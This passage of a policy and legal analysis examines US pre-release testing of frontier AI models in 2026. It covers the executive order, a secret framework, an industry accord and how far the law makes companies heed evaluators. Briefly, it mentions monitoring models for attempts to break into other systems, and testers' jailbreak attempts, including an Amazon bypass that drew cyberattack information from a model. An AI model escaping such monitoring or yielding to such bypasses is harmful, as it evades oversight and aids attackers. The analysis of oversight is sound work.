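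The order also sets no minimum for the government's access. It says "up to 30 days", so a company that provided its model for five days would comply. The period is counted back from the planned release date, which the company sets, so the order creates no mandatory waiting period. For the model due in three weeks, the government could get 21 days of access if the company agreed, and the company could then release the model on schedule whatever the tests had shown.

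Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft from May that would have allowed more time, with up to 90 days of access. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing after inviting AI executives to the Oval Office for it. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", and Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

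The draft order contained the same ban on mandatory licensing as the final order. Some officials had talked about an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves new drugs, but neither version provided for one. The companies' allies won a shorter access period, but the draft had never included a government veto over releases.

The shorter period still matters. If a first round of tests takes two weeks, the company needs four weeks to repair its safeguards, and a retest takes another two, the whole process takes 56 days. That is within a 90-day period but too long for a 30-day one. Under the final order, officials who find a serious problem will often have to ask for extra time, and the company can refuse.

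### The clause against licensing

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing only prevents officials from reading the order's third section as authority for a licensing system. It does not rule out the government stopping a release under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves any powers officials have under those laws.

This matters because the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic only ten days after the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" to the order. That goes too far as a reading of the text, since the department used export control powers and did not need the order's third section. The criticism is much stronger if it concerns what companies could reasonably expect, because a company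 that read the order on 11 June would hardly have guessed that the government was about to take a competitor's models off the market.

The clause also gives companies little protection in court, because the order ends with standard language that it creates no legal rights enforceable against the government. A company that thought officials were running a secret licensing system would have to sue under some other law. A citizen who thought the NSA should have tested a model could not use the order to force it to do so.

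The order contains no penalty for a company that doesn't take part. Levi and colleagues warn that such a company may still find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner. Taft expects that taking part may become an industry norm and that the classified benchmarks may influence later procurement standards. These are reasons to join the process, but a company that joins doesn't have to follow the government's advice. It could give the government the full 30 days, hear a serious warning and launch on schedule, while still doing everything requested in the order.

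Critics took opposite views of the order from the start. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Sanders is right about the order's text, but Thierer was worried about how officials would use it, and the events of June and July partly support his concern.

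### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework was supposed to supply the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists some of them: confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders, the handling of intellectual property, and the choice of trusted partners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Trump's order had called for the companies to help write the rules for their own review, though this is a little uncomfortable.

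The White House met its 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House then declined to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nobody outside knows the exact terms or whether anyone signed them, so it is unclear how much the companies promised.

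Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents, relying on several people briefed on the meetings. They say a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. A closed-source model stays under its developer's control, so customers can use it but not download it. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, the test is broader and vaguer than the order's cyber threshold, and it gives officials more discretion over which models to ask for.

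The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and expressly states that it does not restrict them after release. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The gap is also strange for an evaluator, because advice before release is worth most for open models. If a danger turns up later, a company can withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

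Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers then see more or less what customers will get, including the final safeguards, but they find problems when the company has already booked its launch and has the least time to fix them. The framework seems to make the three-week case the normal one.

Axios also reports that various officials would carry out the review rather than a single office, so it's unclear who would issue a recommendation against release. If the NSA's testers were alarmed and the Commerce Department's were not, the company might receive two opinions and follow the more convenient one. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wants the work done in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

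One reported term comes closer to a standstill. Axios reports that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan takes this to mean that the company's own staff could not freely use the model while the government evaluated it. That would be a burden, since AI companies use their unreleased models for their own research and programming. But Axios does not specify whose employees would be limited. The order asked for protections against insider risk when the government has access to a model, so the limits could apply to government staff instead. Even on Nolan's reading, the restriction would cover the review period, and nothing in the reports suggests that a bad result would prolong it.

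None of these accounts includes a rule for what happens after a negative finding. The framework might still have one, because the reporters relied on what attendees remembered and chose to share. But a written power to refuse a release would be hard to reconcile with the order's clause against licensing, so the framework probably doesn't include that power.

Critics still suspect that the government can block a release in practice. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy nonprofit, and 27 other organizations wrote to Trump to ask for the framework to be published. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government's early access carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The signatories were asking to see the framework, so their claim is an inference about where the process leads, not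 a description of its terms. The Center for American Progress bases a similar argument on the government's conduct, especially its request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 and its later approval of a broad launch.

Secrecy also undermines the framework's own goals. Semafor reported in August that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Companies also can't prepare for a standard they don't know. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

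The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but that description does not show whether the reviewers raised any objections.

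Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relayed a Politico story. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organizations and did not give it to UK AISI, but UK AISI did test OpenAI's Astra before release. The request fits the order's sequence, in which the American government comes before "other trusted partners". As a result, UK AISI, the better-funded evaluator, may see a model late or not at all, which falls far short of the close collaboration that NIST announced in 2024.

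### The White House accord and the Joint Commitment

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" mentioned in news reports from the autumn are the same document. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that Trump posted it under the first name and that its actual title is the second. Duball had already used the second name on 30 September in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The idea of a separate October agreement may come from later commentary, such as the article Londoño published under the second name on 13 October.

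The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories besides Trump as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but do not appear in either NIST announcement of testing agreements.

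The companies have four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and for attempts by the models to break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

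The accord's closing passage is a little firmer than the "believe" and "should" that the former CFIUS official criticized. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, quotes the line "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A court or consumer protection agency might care about that wording. But the companies committed to controls and audits, and a company could honor that commitment while releasing a model against an evaluator's advice.

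The accord gives CAISI no role of its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. But the phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to let a company choose CAISI. CAISI's findings would then go to the board committee, which is supposed to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". That provision is the closest the American documents come to a duty to act on a finding.

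It would do little to delay a launch, though, because the accord sets no date for a repair and does not make release depend on one. In the three-week case, the board committee could let the company launch on time and fix the faulty classifier a month later. The outside auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, but a model can pass that check and still be too dangerous to release if the company designed the controls to do too little.

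The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Since then the government has mostly set up new bodies. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Bessent's department also has a leading role in the June order, so the same people may handle both. On 5 November the Justice Department created a task force with a similar name, which is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called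 the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force has no announced role in deciding which models go on sale.

The companies kept releasing models. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter. It also mentions OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators", outside testers who work partly within the company. They seem to be a version of the accord's third layer, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to bring them in. By early December, the August framework had apparently still not been published, nor had any standards from the companies' promised meetings.

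The table compares the documents on five terms that could give an evaluator's advice some force. "None" means the published text contains no such term. "None announced" and "none reported" are weaker claims, because the full text might contain one.

| Document | Access for the government | Deadline | Duty to wait | Duty to answer a finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
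| Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the two renegotiated ones, May 2026 | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | None announced | None announced | None announced; improvements are "voluntary" | None announced |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Covered frontier models, if the developer agrees | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | None | None |
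| Framework, August 2026 | Closed models close to launch, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days | None reported, but possible limits on staff use during the review | None reported | None reported |
| White House accord, also called the Joint Commitment, September 2026 | None; an outside auditor checks the company's controls | None | None | The company should fix problems, with no date set | None |

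## What the law adds when a company ignores the advice

Suppose CAISI advises in writing against the launch due in three weeks, and the company launches on schedule. No general federal law makes that an offense, and the company has probably not broken a contract. Its public statements to customers and investors could create more legal risk. The written warning is probably the biggest risk, because anyone the model later harms could use it to show that the company knew of the danger.

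The law also limits what the government can do to a company that ignores advice. Officials may argue forcefully for a delay, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. Lawyers disagree about whether releasing an AI model is speech.

### Contracts and memoranda of understanding

Under settled US law, a contract generally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. The terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. When one side is the federal government, the official who signs also needs actual authority to commit it.

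A memorandum of understanding can meet these conditions, since courts care more about a document's contents than its title. It usually doesn't, because people tend to choose this form when they want to write down a plan without taking on legal obligations. Many memoranda include a sentence stating that they are not legally binding, and courts generally respect it.

Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, calls the 2024 memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". This is a journalist's description, not a court's ruling, but it is probably right. The exchange of access for feedback might count as consideration. The bigger obstacles to treating the memoranda as contracts are that the parties probably didn't intend to bind themselves, and that a term like "major new models" is hard to enforce if nobody has defined it.

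Even if a court treated a memorandum as a contract, it would enforce only what the company had promised. Courts read a duty of good faith into contracts, and a company might breach it by handing over its model an hour before launch. But courts use that duty to protect the agreement the parties made, which apparently did not include a promise to delay the release.

An express promise to wait would also be hard to enforce. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, measured by the other side's loss. The Commerce Department would lose almost nothing from an early launch, since the public would suffer most of the damage. The government would therefore need to get a court order stopping the release, called an injunction, before the launch date.

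The promises that Anthropic made in June to get its models back look a little more like a contract. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company "has agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic got something valuable at about the same time, so a government lawyer could argue that the two sides made an exchange. Anthropic could answer that a letter from one side doesn't prove a contract and that "address" could mean almost anything. The dispute may never reach court, because the government could threaten new restrictions much faster than it could sue.

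A company's contracts with its customers may give it a reason to launch. Suppose it has promised a bank access to the new model by 1 November. Many commercial contracts excuse a late delivery if a government order caused it, but CAISI's advice is not an order, so the company might owe the bank compensation for following it. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that developers check whether their contracts need updating before they join the government's testing framework. A clause that excuses delays for safety advice would remove this reason to launch.

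### Cooperative research agreements

CAISI could use a firmer kind of document, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The statute, published by govinfo as *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, defines a CRADA as an agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner for specified research or development. Both can contribute staff, services, equipment and other resources, but only the partner can contribute money.

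NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that CAISI signed a CRADA in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with confidential data. They are studying how to evaluate an AI system when the model, the data or the test must stay secret. It is not publicly known whether the May 2026 agreements with AI companies are also CRADAs, since NIST calls them simply "agreements".

A CRADA is more likely than a memorandum to be an enforceable contract. The statute allows agencies to authorize laboratory directors to sign CRADAs, and each side normally commits resources to a defined project. A company that promised six weeks of access under a CRADA and withdrew after two would find it harder to claim that it had only expressed an intention.

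The statute contains nothing about holding back a product. It gives the head of the agency a 30-day period to reject or change a proposed agreement, but that period has no connection to a product launch. The government also keeps certain rights over inventions that its employees helped to make. In exceptional circumstances, such as an unmet health or safety need, it can make a partner with an exclusive license share the invention with others. That power makes a technology more widely available, so it wouldn't help an evaluator who wanted to restrict a model.

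The statute doesn't forbid the parties from adding a promise to delay release. CAISI could argue that it needs the time to finish its research, including retesting the model after a fix. The company could reply that keeping a product off the market is not a contribution to research. A short delay tied to a retest would be easier to defend than an open-ended one, but this argument rests on the text of the statute, and no well-known court ruling supports it.

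A CRADA could also make the advice harder to publish. The statute prohibits the laboratory from disclosing a partner's trade secrets or confidential business information, and allows it to withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years, including from public records requests. CAISI might therefore get more reliable access to models in exchange for more secrecy about what it finds.

### Broken promises to customers

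Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a company deceives consumers if:

- it makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead them
- they are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the matter is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they buy or do

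The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, though many states have similar laws that let them sue.

How this applies depends on whether the company said it gives CAISI access before release or said it will not release against CAISI's advice. AI companies have said things close to the first. In 2024, Sam Altman welcomed an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models", according to SC Media. In Jackson's article, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says the institute will "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". No company appears to have publicly promised to follow the advice.

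The access statement remains true even if CAISI tests the model and advises against release, and the company launches it the next day. But it could still mislead people in context. Suppose the company's launch page advertises that the US government tested the model. Many customers would assume that the tests went reasonably well. Leaving out CAISI's advice would make the advertisement a half-truth, and the FTC has long treated material half-truths as deceptive. The omission is material only if customers care enough about CAISI's opinion. That is a question of fact, and the FTC would need evidence such as a survey or sales documents.

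The company's promise to follow the advice becomes false on the day it releases the model. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, so its case would be fairly strong if the promise was still on the company's website when customers signed up. The company could protect itself by publicly withdrawing the promise a month before the release. New customers would then have no reason to rely on it, although people who had already paid for a year's subscription might still complain.

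The best precedents are privacy cases. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the resulting order and the law. A company that breaks a promise for the first time usually faces an order about its future conduct, with large penalties if it violates the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also made it harder for the FTC to get money for consumers. So an AI company might reasonably expect to lose less money from its first deception case than from delaying a release by a month.

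The FTC could also call the launch unfair, even if the company had made no promise. It would have to show that the launch caused or was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. CAISI's findings would be useful evidence. But a popular model has large benefits, and the FTC would be making a novel argument about a risk that might not have harmed anyone yet.

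### Misleading statements to investors

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which also covers shares in private companies. A fact is material under this rule if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in light of all the available information. The table shows what an investor must prove and how each requirement applies to the two statements.

| What the investor has to prove | "We give CAISI access before release" | "We will not release against CAISI's advice" |
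|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement about something material | Only if the company cites the tests in a way that hides an important result | Yes, if the company didn't mean the promise when it made or repeated it |
| Intent to deceive, or in most courts serious recklessness | The speaker had read CAISI's advice | Internal plans showed that the company would launch regardless |
| Reliance on the statement when buying or selling shares | The investor took the tests as reassurance | The investor counted on the company to wait |
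| A loss that the deception caused | Shares fell when the advice came out | Shares fell when the broken promise or the hidden risk came out |

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A company that never mentions CAISI to investors may be safer than one that boasts about being tested and leaves out the result. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to say as little as possible, though other securities rules may require a public company to disclose a serious risk.

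In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the court treated it as fraud when a company sold an option to buy shares while secretly intending never to honor it. For an AI company, the directors' intention at the time they make a promise matters most. If they sincerely promised in March to follow CAISI's advice and changed their minds in October, the March promise was probably not fraudulent. If they repeated it to investors in November, after deciding to launch regardless, they would face much greater legal risk.

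Investors also have to prove that they lost money. If the company ignores the advice and its shares go up, they have nothing to recover. A claim becomes realistic after an incident, when the share price falls and the public learns about the advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act sooner, because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

Vague statements rarely support a legal claim, because judges often dismiss lines like "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A company worried about lawsuits will therefore prefer vague promises to precise ones, even though precise ones are more useful to everyone else.

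### The warning as evidence of negligence

Negligence is mostly state law and varies in its details. The injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. CAISI's warning would help most in showing a lack of reasonable care, because the company could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

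Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a month's delay would cost the company $200 million and let it repair a classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks. The company estimates a 1 percent chance that the unrepaired model will contribute to an attack causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, less than the cost of the delay, so launching looks reasonable. CAISI then tests the model and puts the chance at 5 percent. The expected loss rises to $500 million, and launching looks careless. These figures are invented and juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the warning changes the case in the same way.

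A company can still disagree with CAISI. If its engineers checked the finding, found a flaw in the test and wrote down their reasons before the launch, a jury might well side with the company. If someone there wrote in an email that the launch date was more important, that would badly hurt the company's defense. In many states, the email could also help justify punitive damages, which courts award to punish behavior such as consciously disregarding other people's safety.

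The warning has to match the harm. If CAISI warned about cyberattacks and someone used the model to help make a poison, the warning would prove little. The victim would also have to link the attack to the model, which is difficult if the attacker could have got the same help from a competitor's model.

Another problem is that courts often hesitate to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. They are more willing to do so when the crime was foreseeable, and the warning would help show that it was. Many victims of a cyberattack lose only money, and negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses. A hospital patient injured during a network shutdown would have a better case than a retailer that lost a week's sales.

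Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's maker. This early ruling concerned harm to a user and did not settle what a developer owes to a stranger whom a user attacks.

A victim would also need to get hold of the warning. Parties to a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents, even confidential ones. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its 2026 analysis of the June executive order that someone might later subpoena the data companies share with the order's vulnerability clearinghouse. A classified warning, which might contain some of the most alarming findings, would be harder to get because the government can ask a court to keep state secrets out of a case.

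Ropes & Gray also expects that voluntary frameworks with broad participation will tend to become "de facto standards of care". If most leading companies wait when CAISI advises them to, a jury may think that any careful company would have waited. But industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so a court can still find that a whole industry was careless, or that one company had a good reason to act differently.

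This makes negligence law the strongest legal support for CAISI's advice, but it may also discourage companies from asking for the advice in writing. A lawyer might suggest getting it by phone, or not having the model tested at all. Refusing a test is also risky, because a jury could wonder why the company refused. A likely lawsuit raises the expected penalty for launching in the inequality from the discussion of leverage, but the increase may be too small to change the decision of a company that expects to sell the model for a year before anything goes wrong.

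### When a court can review the advice

A company that thinks CAISI's advice is wrong might ask a judge to overturn it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a "final agency action" in court. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court gave two conditions for finality. The agency must have finished deciding, so a draft or an interim finding doesn't count. Its action must also determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

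*Bennett* concerned advice similar to an evaluator's. In an opinion on an irrigation project in Oregon and California, the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that two endangered fish species needed minimum water levels in certain reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they wanted the water. The government argued that the opinion was only advice to the Bureau of Reclamation, the agency that ran the project. The court held that the opinion was final because it changed the bureau's legal position. The bureau could harm some of the fish without facing penalties only if it followed the opinion's conditions.

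CAISI's advice has no comparable effect. A signed report might meet the first condition, since CAISI would have finished its evaluation. But the report doesn't change the company's legal rights, so the company can ignore it and probably can't challenge it in court.

A leak might hurt the company's sales, but courts usually require legal consequences, not just practical ones, before they will review an agency's advice. They make exceptions when an agency treats guidance it calls nonbinding as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court reviewed a guidance document partly because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as a rule. If officials routinely punished companies that released models against CAISI's advice, a company could make a similar argument.

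The White House has tried to rule out that interpretation. When OpenAI received the go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The statement would help the government argue that there was no final decision to review. It would also help any company that later launched against advice show that it had been free to do so.

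Advice to a more senior official is even harder to challenge. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review recommendations to close military bases because the president had the final say. If the White House acted after receiving advice from CAISI, the company would have to challenge that action rather than the advice. Export controls are also hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted the Commerce Department's use of them from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

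A member of the public cannot get a court to make CAISI oppose a release, either. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but no law requires CAISI to make a recommendation.

If a new statute shielded companies from penalties when they followed CAISI's advice, the advice would start to look like the opinion in *Bennett*, and companies could probably challenge it. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a law before agencies could require approval for AI releases. They also worry that normal administrative procedure is too slow for AI. Giving the advice legal force would therefore bring lawsuits and probably some delay, but it would also let a company correct an evaluator's mistake.

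### When pressure becomes coercion

Informal government pressure on private companies is often called jawboning. AEI, a conservative think tank, describes it as informal censorship. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing publications it considered objectionable for young people. The commission couldn't punish anyone, but it could recommend prosecution, and it told the distributor that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done about the listed publications. The distributor stopped selling the books.

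The Supreme Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice, because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats. Officials had used those threats to suppress books without a proper legal process, which violated the publishers' First Amendment right to free speech.

The Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed this rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The court held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power to punish the NRA's advocacy. The court had not examined the evidence because, at that early stage of a case, courts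 assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true.

Officials can still criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not say things a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts often look at the official's tone and authority, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. The court accepted these as useful guides and stressed that judges should consider them together. An offer to overlook violations can be just as coercive as a threat to prosecute them.

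An ordinary CAISI report would pass easily, because it would only describe what the testers found and perhaps recommend a delay, and CAISI has no power to punish anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Bantam Books* also allows officials to consult with people if they are genuinely helping them comply with the law. Sharing test results so that a company can fix its model is similar, although CAISI's advice is not about compliance with a particular law.

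The report would look different if it came with a note saying that companies that launch against advice tend to have problems with export licenses. CAISI's lack of power to punish would not necessarily protect it, since the Rhode Island commission had no such power either. Companies would know that CAISI belongs to the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic.

The request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 release is a harder case. Gizmodo reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The timing, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, would support a claim of coercion. But the government called it a request, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI or offered it leniency, so a judge would want to know what officials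 said in private.

Proof of coercion alone would not be enough, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce the law, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion in *Vullo*. A plaintiff also has to show how the coercion violated someone's freedom of speech, which may be the hardest part for an AI company.

### Is releasing a model speech?

An AI company has the easiest case when officials object to what its model says. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) cites two First Amendment experts who thought *Vullo* put the companies in a strong legal position to resist pressure over their chatbots' answers about Trump. A government that delayed a model for giving unflattering answers about the president would have great difficulty defending itself.

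The digital rights group EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional problems as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. Courts in those cases recognized that code can express ideas. But EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its answers. They also think it probably protects what people write with a model's help, but not the model as a speaker with rights of its own. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program and the academic paper that explained it, and a district court treated his software as speech. Mark and Scher note that the question remains open because the case did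 not produce a binding precedent, and later courts have considered how far a piece of software communicates ideas and how far it simply performs a function.

This approach seems to favor the government when the concern is a dangerous capability. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. Similar reasoning could support a rule against releasing a model that can break into hospital networks, but not a rule against releasing one that gives "harmful" political opinions.

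If releasing a model is speech, requiring approval first would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it happens, and courts are very suspicious of those. Mark and Scher still expect an approval system to survive if it has proper procedural safeguards. In older film licensing cases, courts required quick decisions and prompt access to a court. An informal request from the White House has neither, so a company that could prove coercion might have a better case against an informal hold than against a formal licensing law. This argument rests on older cases, and judges might not accept it for AI.

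Forcing a company to publish CAISI's advice could raise free-speech problems too. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. A company could therefore object even to a law that only makes it explain a launch, as well as to one that stops the launch.

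Retaliation claims avoid much of this debate because they concern the company's own statements rather than the status of its model. The company must show that officials punished it for something it said. Under the standard test, the government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same anyway. EFF reports that a court issued a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, which EFF considers punishment for the company's public refusal to allow certain military uses. The ruling was temporary, but it shows that a court can act quickly when there is evidence of a retaliatory motive.

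The June export controls are a less obvious case of retaliation. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the technical grounds for the order without directly accusing the government of retaliating. If a company released a model against CAISI's advice and officials then restricted it, the officials could cite the advice as their reason. A written recommendation from before the dispute would be good evidence that they had acted on safety grounds.

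Winning such a case may also bring the company little. According to the encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, an appeals court later granted immunity to Vullo, a state official, because the law had not clearly forbidden pressure on the insurers' nonexpressive business. The Supreme Court has made it even harder to get damages from federal officials who violate the First Amendment, so an AI company would mostly have to seek an injunction, and would need it within days to save a launch date.

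## What happened when Washington intervened in 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the launches of two companies' best models. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered it to keep them from foreign users, which led the company to switch both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected customers, and OpenAI agreed. There is no public sign that an evaluator recommended either step.

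### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, and its classifiers passed risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving trusted organizations powerful models for cyber defense.

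According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

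Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the week-old executive order on frontier models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Amazon researchers had got the model to provide information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Amazon may have tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to invent a problem.

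Amodei and senior officials held several calls on Friday. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

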